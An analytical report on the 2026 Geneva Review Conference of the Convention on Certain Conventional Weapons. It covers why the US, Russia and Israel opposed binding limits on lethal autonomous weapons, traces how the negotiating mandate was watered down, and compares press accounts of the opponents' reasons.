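# Why the US, Russia and Israel opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons in 2026, and where China stood

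## Autonomous weapons and the decision before the Geneva conference

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. United Nations papers call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Since 2013 governments have discussed whether these weapons need their own rules, mostly in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). From 16 to 21 November 2026 the Convention's 128 parties met to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. About 100 states wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. The meeting ended with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but whether it will be legally binding is still undecided. China is often listed as an opponent too, though reports of its position conflict.

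### The weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC adds that the user will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A person still switches the weapon on and may limit the area, the hours and the kind of target. After that, a sensor reading that matches a stored profile triggers the strike, perhaps long after anyone last looked at the scene.

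The definition covers both a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles in automatic mode and a drone that searches a town for vehicles to hit. This breadth is one reason the ICRC does not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

The draft text before negotiators in March 2026 was worded slightly differently. ThePrint reported that it covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The extra verb could matter because a government might argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if it only selects among targets a person has already identified.

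A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot, who may be a continent away, watches the video, chooses the target and fires. Some newer drones are harder to classify. The operator picks a target, and software tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones also fall outside the definition because a person selected the target, but a small change in the software could bring them inside it.

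AI software that recommends targets to a person differs from an autonomous weapon, though news coverage often conflates the two. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes the US bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 175 people. The US military's targeting included input from Maven, an AI system that Palantir operates. Neither Maven nor the staff who reviewed its target data flagged that the site had become a school. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike, because people reviewed the target data beforehand, even if their review was inadequate.

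Weapons that do meet the definition seem to be rarer in combat. Activists cited in the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) say that in a few places armies have used drones that can strike independently, but that nobody has deployed them widely yet.

### The law that already applies

The opponents argue above all that existing law is enough, so it helps to know what that law requires. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, is the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict. Four of its rules come up constantly in the Geneva talks:

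- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.
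- **Legal review:** a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances.

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind every state under customary law. The duty to review whether new weapons are legal comes from a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined that treaty, though the US military reviews new weapons under its own rules.

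Governments in the talks agree that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The first of the guiding principles they adopted in 2019 is that this law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", and the United States (2020) called that principle foundational. They disagree about whether rules this general give a commander enough guidance. The proportionality rule, for example, requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. With an autonomous weapon, that person must do this before activation, for every strike the weapon might make.

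Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach. In the ICRC's version, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. They would restrict the rest by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Both tiers are based on the idea of human control, meaning how far people must direct, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. There is no agreed measure of human control, and the March 2026 draft's phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" leaves much to the interpretation of whoever judges the context.

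### The Convention and the road to 2026

The Convention's main text bans no weapon. The bans and limits are in protocols, separate agreements that a state accepts or declines one by one. The five so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. The ICRC often cites the protocol on blinding lasers because states banned those weapons before their use had spread. The precedent is fair but old. The newest protocol dates from 2003. In 2006 the parties failed to agree on another, on mines other than anti-personnel mines, after what Austria's delegate called "five years of intensive work", according to the United Nations record of that meeting.

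A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States or Russia could in principle let others negotiate one and decline to join. A wish not to be bound therefore does not fully explain their resistance to the negotiations themselves.

The parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference to make larger decisions. The 2026 conference was the seventh. Its Main Committee II considers proposals for new protocols and autonomous weapons. Between conferences, the Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which is open to any party, does the detailed work. The parties set the group's mandate, which defines what it should work on, by when, and towards what kind of text. Only the parties can adopt what the group recommends.

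The Convention's parties make every decision by consensus, which in their practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. One government can therefore block the other 127. It can also threaten to block them in order to weaken a text line by line, which leaves less evidence than an open objection.

The parties first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they mandated an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed between 2014 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference then set up the expert group, which first met in November 2017. For that session the US submitted *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which describes the law of war as "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons, a position it had largely kept in 2026.

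The 2026 deadline came from outside the Convention, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called on states on 5 October 2023 to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The Associated Press later described 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, a much easier target. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

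In between, the Convention's parties had agreed in November 2023 on a more modest step, a mandate for their expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" here is any agreed text, binding or not. The group was to meet ten days a year, and the parties encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025, as Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, noted at the time. The November meeting lost more than a day because Russia blocked the rules of procedure, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, an account by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

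The expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft known as the "rolling text" and revised it from session to session during thirty days of formal meetings over three years. By March 2026 he was saying that states would realistically miss the Secretary-General's deadline. On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, warning, "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus, after late deletions that Austria objected to. The group's mandate was then complete, and the Review Conference had to decide what, if anything, would replace it.

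### Four proposals for the next mandate

By 16 November, four proposals were circulating. They differed on how long the work should last and, more importantly, on whether it had to produce a protocol or could produce another kind of instrument, such as voluntary guidelines.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with three negotiating sessions totalling twenty-five days in 2027 and a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The author, Magnus Løvold, covers the talks in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that advocates for international law, and his accounts are detailed but plainly favour a treaty. The seven asked negotiators to build on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September, but did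 not say which weapons the protocol should prohibit.

On 22 October a larger coalition of about 50 states called on the conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on The Guardian, lists Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany among them, and reports the same proposed terms of three sessions and 25 days in 2027. Britain did not back the call.

A day later Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair Main Committee II, released his own draft mandate. It provided for fifteen negotiating days in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. This was only five days more than the seven states wanted, spread over two years instead of one, and it kept what mattered most to them, which was a mandate to negotiate a binding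 protocol. Most supporters of a treaty seem to have found this acceptable. Early in the conference week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Britain, France and Germany proposed to negotiate an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch. She described the proposal to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times as *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). If both reports are right, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate in October but by mid-November were promoting a proposal that did not guarantee a treaty. They may have meant it as a compromise with the opponents. One diplomat told Reuters that every option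 was still open, including an agreement with binding and non-binding parts.

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed that the expert group continue for five more years, until roughly the next Review Conference, and produce a non-binding instrument. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quoted the paper for Newsweek. The proposal set a definite product and timetable, so it offered more than further talks, but it ruled out a treaty at the end.

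On the eve of the conference, Russia had not publicly stated a position, Reuters reported. But its delegate had strongly hinted at one at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said Russia hoped for a new mandate under which the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions". That would rule out negotiating even a voluntary text, a position that went well beyond Washington's.

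### How many states wanted a treaty

Reports from November give the number of supporting states as about 70, about 100 or 130, sometimes with two of these figures in one article. The figures are compatible because they count different things. All three come from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, or from its monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research.

The figure of 130 is the broadest of the three. It covers every state that has expressed general support for a legally binding instrument since the monitoring began, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The list is not limited to parties to the Convention. In a guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, counted 66 UN members outside the Convention. These states have no say over a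 mandate in Geneva.

The figure "about 70" refers to states that were ready to negotiate on one particular text, the expert group's draft elements. By 4 September 2026, 76 states had said this text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the Convention. Support had grown from 44 states in November 2025, when Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of a group that included France, Germany and Pakistan. The total reached 46 by the end of that year. Another 26 states joined at the March 2026 session, many of them through a statement by the African parties, and four more joined in the final session.

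Some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a binding treaty and have said only that they would negotiate an instrument on this basis, so the group is not simply a more committed subset of the 130. The 76 also endorsed versions of the text that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the deletions of the last week.

The figure of about 100 probably comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally from the midpoint of the Review Conference. Like the figure of 130, it counts states that support a binding instrument, but only at that one meeting. That would explain why it is lower, since many of the 130 are not parties. If all 98 were parties, they made up about three quarters of the 128 parties, which fits the Reuters report that most of them favoured negotiating a binding agreement.

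On 29 October 2026 an even larger group, 163 states, voted for a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling on the Convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution did not specify a treaty, so a government content with voluntary guidelines could vote for it. The total is therefore too high as a measure of support for binding rules, but it does show how isolated the five governments that opposed negotiations were.

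Opposition to a binding text is somewhat wider than those five. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, estimated that about a dozen states were opposed. They carried more weight in the expert group than their number suggests. Automated Decision Research logged who spoke at the March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had declared no position. Russia spoke more often than any other participant.

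Because the conference decides by consensus, none of these majorities could carry a decision in November. The Convention has one majority procedure, which the campaign urged states to use if the conference failed. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that Article 8 allows a state or group of states to propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If 65 or more agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the Convention. The September count of 70 parties exceeds that threshold. But the joint statements that many of them signed were about negotiating within the Convention and towards a consensus outcome, and these governments may not be willing to go ahead over the objections of the United States and Russia.

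## What the opponents did in Geneva and how their reasons were reported

### The dispute over observers

A single objection can stop work in the Convention's meetings. Russia began using that power four days before the conference opened, over a matter unrelated to autonomous weapons. The annual meetings of two existing protocols, on explosive remnants of war and on mines and booby traps, took place in Geneva on 12 and 13 November. Russia would not approve the agenda, the rules of procedure or the organisation of work unless the meetings restricted when observer organisations could speak. Neither meeting adopted its agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026).

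Observers may attend and speak but have no part in decisions. Russia objected to one of them, the European Union, which has attended since the first Review Conference in 1995. In recent years the EU has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 13 November a Russian representative accused it of abusing "its status as an observer in this forum to politicise the discussion".

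Russia offered to let work go ahead if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole slot "will be stopped" if any party complained of a breach. A remark about Ukraine from the EU could then have stopped all the campaign groups from speaking. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would take power away from the conference president. The United States sided with the Europeans in objecting to the conditions, as did Panama and Britain.

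Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. On Monday 16 November the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni opened the Review Conference, and Russia blocked the agenda in the first session, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegations got around the veto by talking informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays reports from Politico and the American broadcaster NPR that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept the observers out. If so, the EU and the campaigners ended up with less than the end-of-day slot Russia had offered them the week before.

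Because the last two days of bargaining over the mandate were informal, outsiders depend on what delegates told reporters and campaigners, and on drafts that people in the room saw on a screen. But anyone can check Russia's complaint of 13 November against the UN's transcript.

On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to parts of the conference's final report that were unrelated to the main dispute, according to InternetUA's *США, росія й Ізраїль виступили проти переговорів про обмеження розвитку «роботів-убивць»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters and Euronews. Russia was still stalling on Friday, the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that afternoon. Several states outside the Convention were shut out of the negotiations, and on the final day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair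 about the exclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian.

Diplomats in the talks told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering and not working in good faith. If they are right, the quarrel over the EU was a pretext, and Thursday's demands are consistent with that. But Russia had just halted two meetings on mines and leftover munitions, where no mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake, and it had held up the parties' annual meeting over procedure in November 2023. Its grievance therefore looks genuine and older than this conference. The dispute also helped Russia avoid a mandate, because it used up time at a five-day conference.

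### How the mandate lost its content

The text under discussion was committee chair Elmer Schialer's draft mandate for a protocol by 2028. It had majority support, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts stood in square brackets, which in UN drafting mark words that delegations have not agreed. Løvold followed the wording from there, and his account is the most detailed one of the final night:

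| When | Wording under discussion | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | "negotiate" a "protocol" | Starting point: a protocol is legally binding on the states that accept it |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Nothing yet, but no operative wording was secure |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules became an extra, to be developed only "where appropriate" |
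| Friday night | A plain "protocol" again | Little: the unexplained word "framework" went |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a protocol |
| Later still | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any assurance that some part would be binding |
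| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate, and any mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes that the term "framework protocol" puzzled the delegates. A framework treaty normally sets out general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements. The Convention is already a treaty of that kind, with five protocols under it, so nobody could explain what a framework protocol would add. The more important change in the Friday text concerned the agreement's content. On Thursday delegates had produced a heavily qualified sentence under which the agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". A protocol on those lines would have been binding but might have changed very little.

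France wanted a "hybrid document" with both binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Politico's reporting in Stanciuc. The "binding and non-binding" wording resembles France's request. A compromise that two large European governments could accept was therefore on the screen for part of the night, and it would have guaranteed at least some binding rules.

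At about 2:00, the draft replaced that guarantee with a promise of "prohibitions and restrictions", the wording of the two-tier approach. This committed nobody to a treaty, because governments can write prohibitions into a voluntary text. Russia still refused the draft, reportedly objecting both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia objected to negotiating at all and to the idea that the result should forbid anything. A government that only wanted to avoid being bound could have accepted the 2:00 text, argued for a voluntary outcome over the next two years, and vetoed anything else. Delegates heard informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Diplomats sometimes claim missing instructions as a bargaining tactic, but this claim matches what Russia's delegate had said openly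 in September, when he wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the Geneva mandate did not rule out a treaty. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted the finished treaty. But that resolution called for a convention, while the Geneva mandate refers only to "an instrument". A government that wants voluntary guidelines or a restatement of existing law can argue, with some justification, that the mandate covers that.

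The parties already decide everything by consensus, so the phrase "by consensus" in the mandate doesn't change their practice, but it does put the veto in writing. That will make it harder for anyone to propose a vote in 2028. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that the Convention's consensus practice has gradually turned "from an aspiration to a requirement".

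The result is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the expert group was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate is for the instrument itself, and the group must report back in 2028. According to Politico, the decision places the work under humanitarian law but does not mention binding force. NPR reported that the decision was announced at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

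A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the majority gave up so much because it feared leaving with nothing. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria all softened their positions in the last hours. The fear was reasonable, because the expert group had completed its mandate in September and without a new decision the Convention would have had no body working on autonomous weapons. There was also a reasonable case for letting the talks fail openly. That would have given supporters a strong reason to invoke Article 8 or start negotiations elsewhere, whereas any government reluctant to do so can now reply that talks are under way until 2028. Which choice was better depends on how many of the supporting states would have negotiated without the US and Russia, and nobody tested that in November.

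### Reactions to the outcome

The officials who had organised the talks were the most positive about them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she granted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had chaired the conference and had an interest in its success, but the ministry accurately described the decision as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument.

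Disappointed campaigners criticized the decision. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussion for years. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told The Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months, and she rejected the American proposal of five years. The main military powers stayed out of the negotiations she used as examples, which is one reason those went quickly.

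Governments that had wanted a treaty sounded more resigned than angry. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that an unnamed diplomat told Reuters the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". That seems a fair summary of the mandate, which neither promises a treaty nor rules one out, and sets a deadline three years earlier than Washington wanted.

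Others questioned the Convention itself. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Løvold that the result "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". The Guardian added that the Convention had produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, which is true only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on clearing up explosive remnants. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside the Convention. Her models were the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which supporters negotiated elsewhere after talks in Geneva stalled.

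### How the three governments differed

The headlines group the United States, Russia and Israel together, but their conduct that week had little in common.

Most accounts put Russia first among the opponents. Reuters attributed the weak outcome to "opposition from Russia" in its opening sentence, before it mentioned anyone else. The Guardian wrote of Russia's "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics". Its diplomatic sources explicitly contrasted Russia with the American delegates, who they said had been looking for a path to a consensus text. Other evidence supports this contrast, at least in how the two delegations behaved. The United States had opposed Russia's conditions on observers, and it brought a written proposal that specified a product and an end date.

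The Americans were hardly more flexible on substance. On the first day, after Russia had blocked the agenda, they repeated their proposal for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Guardian reported that the Americans remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It also reported that they told the conference Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week.

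Løvold is more critical of the Americans. In his headline he blames both the United States and Russia, and he describes them "chipping away at the text" together. It matters that Lex International wants a treaty and that its founder, Fihn, was among the critics the Associated Press quoted. Løvold's account of the wording is probably sound, because the final text he gives matches the other reports and many delegates could have corrected him. He gives less evidence for blaming both governments. Every specific objection he records from the last night came from Russia, and he gives no example of a phrase that the United States struck out that week.

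That does not clear the Americans, because when one government refuses everything, the others need not reveal what they would reject. The majority made its concessions to win over both Washington and Moscow, so it evidently expected American resistance. Schialer's original draft would very likely have failed even without Russia, since the United States had said in writing that it ruled out a treaty. The 2:00 text might have passed if Russia had agreed. It left the question of legal force open, which the Americans could accept if they were confident of steering the result, and Løvold mentions only Russian objections to it.

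The United States and Russia both keep their veto, but neither got its opening position. The United States had wanted five years and an explicitly voluntary instrument. It accepted two years, with the question of whether the instrument would be voluntary left open. Russia had wanted discussion but accepted drafting. Løvold's conclusion that both governments "got what they had sought" is therefore true of the veto but otherwise overstates their success. Both still came much closer to getting what they wanted than the hundred or so states that had asked for a binding protocol.

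Reports of the Geneva talks contain little about Israel's part in them. Reuters named it among the opponents, and two EU diplomats told Politico that it resisted binding rules, along with the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. Neither report attributed a statement or a specific objection to Israel. Løvold's and the Associated Press's accounts of the outcome do not mention it. The Guardian's account, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, mentions Israel's use of AI-supported targeting in Gaza but nothing its delegates did in Geneva. Even in Israel's own press, The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* only lists the country alongside the United States and Russia as opposed.

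The evidence that Israel opposed binding limits is stronger than the evidence of what it did in Geneva. Its October vote against the General Assembly resolution is on record. In Geneva, Russia was blocking the agenda and the Americans were offering an alternative, so Israel had no need to put effort into defending a position that others were defending, or to risk goodwill over it. Its delegates may also have said more in closed meetings than anyone told reporters.

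The diplomats' lists also show that the resistance was wider than three countries. The Guardian reported that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany resisted being bound by a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reported that European and NATO states, groups that include four of those six countries, had expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. France's hybrid document suggests how both reports could be true, since a government may be willing to negotiate a protocol and still want its demanding parts to be voluntary. Such a government could be counted as a supporter or an opponent, depending on whether reporters asked about talks or obligations.

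### What the press gave as the reasons

Accounts of why these governments objected differ more than accounts of what they did. Reuters' report from the eve of the conference reached Russian readers through Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a short summary in the Moscow business daily. Kommersant then published a longer article of its own on 22 November, Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026), whose title means roughly "A mechanical response" and which set out to explain why Russia and the United States had opposed a ban. The main accounts compare as follows:

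| Account | Opponents it names | Reason or motive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 16 November, in Kommersant | US, Russia, Israel | Existing humanitarian law is enough | Diplomatic sources |
| Kommersant, 22 November | Russia, US, Israel "and a number of other countries" | The demands were premature and excessive | The newspaper's own summary, close to Russian official statements |
| The Guardian, in Bot Mutiny | Russia above all; also the US, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany | Existing law is enough, according to some of them | Diplomats in the talks |
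| Associated Press, in ABC News | Russia and the US | They want a freer hand to develop such weapons | The agency's own wording, next to campaigners' complaints |
| Løvold | Russia and the US | Russia: no instructions to negotiate | Delegates in the corridors and drafts on the screen |

China is on none of these lists of opponents, and The Guardian counted it among the states willing to have a new protocol.

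The grouping of the United States, Russia and Israel comes in large part from a single news agency. On 21 November Reuters wrote that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel" did not. The Jerusalem Post printed this. Kommersant's *Переговоры ООН по автономному оружию завершились без обязывающих ограничений* (2026) summarised it for Russian readers, and InternetUA took it from another Ukrainian site that had taken it from Reuters. These reports therefore count as one source. The word "like", which marked the three countries as examples, was also dropped in the retelling. Reuters had not always named the same examples. In early September the headline of its story *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), which was sourced to diplomats, named only two countries. Politico's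 sources offer some separate support for including Israel, and so does Israel's vote in October.

Some headlines also misstated what the three governments had opposed. A Jerusalem Post headline on the Reuters story said that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed talks on regulation by 2028, but any of the three could have blocked the decision to hold those talks, and none did. Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) said that they had come out against a ban on "killer robots". They had opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which under the two-tier approach would ban only some autonomous weapons. Kommersant's wording makes their position sound more moderate, because it describes an objection to a ban rather than to negotiating.

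Russian officials had described the matter the same way. On 19 October Oleg Postnikov, head of the foreign ministry's non-proliferation and arms control department, said Moscow saw no grounds for an immediate ban, according to RT's *МИД* (2026). The ministry also declined to support the "efforts of radically minded states", in the words of Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026). AiF's *МИД* (2026) reported that another Russian official, Konstantin Vorontsov, said on the opening day of the conference that Russia considered additional restrictions unnecessary.

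These statements qualify Reuters' remark that Russia had not made its position public before the conference. Russia had not said which mandate it would accept, but its general view had appeared in the Russian press a month beforehand.

Kommersant's phrase "premature and excessive" is a fair summary of these two Russian officials' remarks. "Premature" fits Postnikov's rejection of an immediate ban, and "excessive" fits Vorontsov's claim that the existing restrictions suffice. But Kommersant applied the phrase to the United States and Israel too, and it fits them much less well, because only Russian officials are on record giving that explanation in those terms. Nobody in Geneva had proposed the immediate ban that Postnikov rejected. Even the seven states with the fastest timetable wanted a year of negotiations first, and each government could then have decided whether to accept the protocol.

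Kommersant did report the other side, quoting Brazil's delegate, the Pope and the president of the Red Cross. It also recalled that governments had agreed in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and then said that supporters of a protocol wanted far tougher measures. In that order, the demand for a treaty looks like an addition to something already settled, which is close to how the opponents see it. Supporters would reply that the 2019 principle settles very little without rules for applying it.

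"Existing law is enough" and "it is too early" are different arguments, although reporters often treated them as one. Someone who thinks existing law is enough has no reason to want a treaty in 2028 or later, while someone who thinks a treaty is premature should be able to say what would have to change first. Governments have formally made both arguments. In its official paper of 4 November, the United States openly preferred a voluntary instrument.

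The Associated Press wrote that Russia, like other leading developers of AI weapons such as the United States, "wants a freer hand". The sentence begins with advocacy groups complaining of obstruction, so it is unclear whether the judgement is the reporter's or the campaigners'. No official from either country stated this motive in the story. It may still be right, since governments seldom announce such motives, but the evidence for it has to come from what these states are building and buying, and from how they behave when a proposed rule would require them to give something up.

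## The argument that existing humanitarian law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel have each told the United Nations that humanitarian law as it stands can regulate autonomous weapons. No government sets the argument out in quite this order, but it has four steps:

1. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including weapons that nobody has built yet.
2. Its duties fall on states and people, who cannot hand them to a machine.
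3. States check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, so an unlawful one need never reach the battlefield.
4. A new rule would therefore either repeat the law or forbid weapons that people can use lawfully.

Supporters of a treaty agree that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people are responsible for complying with it. But they think legal review achieves less than opponents suppose, and they reject the conclusion that existing law is enough.

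### The governments' own statements

Israel makes the broadest claim. In 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that humanitarian law "provides a sufficient legal framework for any future use of LAWS" in armed conflict. Because "any future use" includes weapons not yet designed, the claim has to rest on how general the rules are rather than on evidence about particular systems.

The United States made a more qualified version of the argument. In its 2024 submission, it wrote that existing humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". It said that the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx systems and the Patriot air-defence system have selected and engaged targets for decades "without legal controversy". But it also said that states should spell out how each general rule applies to autonomous weapons, rather than only reaffirm the rules. The United States,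 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain had already proposed draft articles for this purpose. The articles would bar states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause harm that would invariably be excessive, or to carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

In September 2026 the American delegate still listed "a further elaboration of how existing IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply" among the expert group's unfinished tasks, according to the United Nations transcript. So the American position is that the existing rules are enough but have not yet been explained well enough. The working paper of 4 November put the burden of proof on those who want new bans. Washington argued, Edwards reported, that no one has yet made the case for such bans or shown that these weapons are indiscriminate by nature or cause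 excessive injury.

Oleg Postnikov of the foreign ministry gave Russia's fullest statement in an interview that the news agency Interfax published on 19 October 2026. He said that international law contains "a wide range of restrictions" that make warfare more humane, and that "today we see no convincing grounds for introducing additional restrictions". He called conscientious compliance by all states the key to reducing the risks of military AI, and stressed that the law's requirements "apply to people, not to weapons systems". His deputy, Konstantin Vorontsov, went further than the American position on the opening day of the conference, when, according to RT, he said that Moscow saw no need to revise or adapt the rules for such weapons.

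Postnikov also said that states need to analyse carefully how existing law applies to military AI before they discuss further regulation, which fits badly with the rest of his interview. If states have not done that analysis, nobody can yet know that existing law is sufficient. Postnikov can claim at most that nobody has shown it to be insufficient, which is roughly what "no convincing grounds" means.

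Russia makes the same argument about other weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate opposed any discussion of explosive weapons in populated areas, arguing that existing regulation was sufficient. This consistency suggests that evidence specific to autonomous weapons is unlikely to change Russia's position.

Russia and the United States share this argument, but it has not made them allies. The United States has promoted "responsible" military AI through a political declaration since 2023. Postnikov dismissed this Western idea as a way to preserve the lead of a few Western countries. Interfax reported that in the same interview he said Washington "categorically" rejected any limits on using these weapons. About two weeks later, the United States proposed a non-binding instrument, which is a weak form of limit.

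### What a person can foresee

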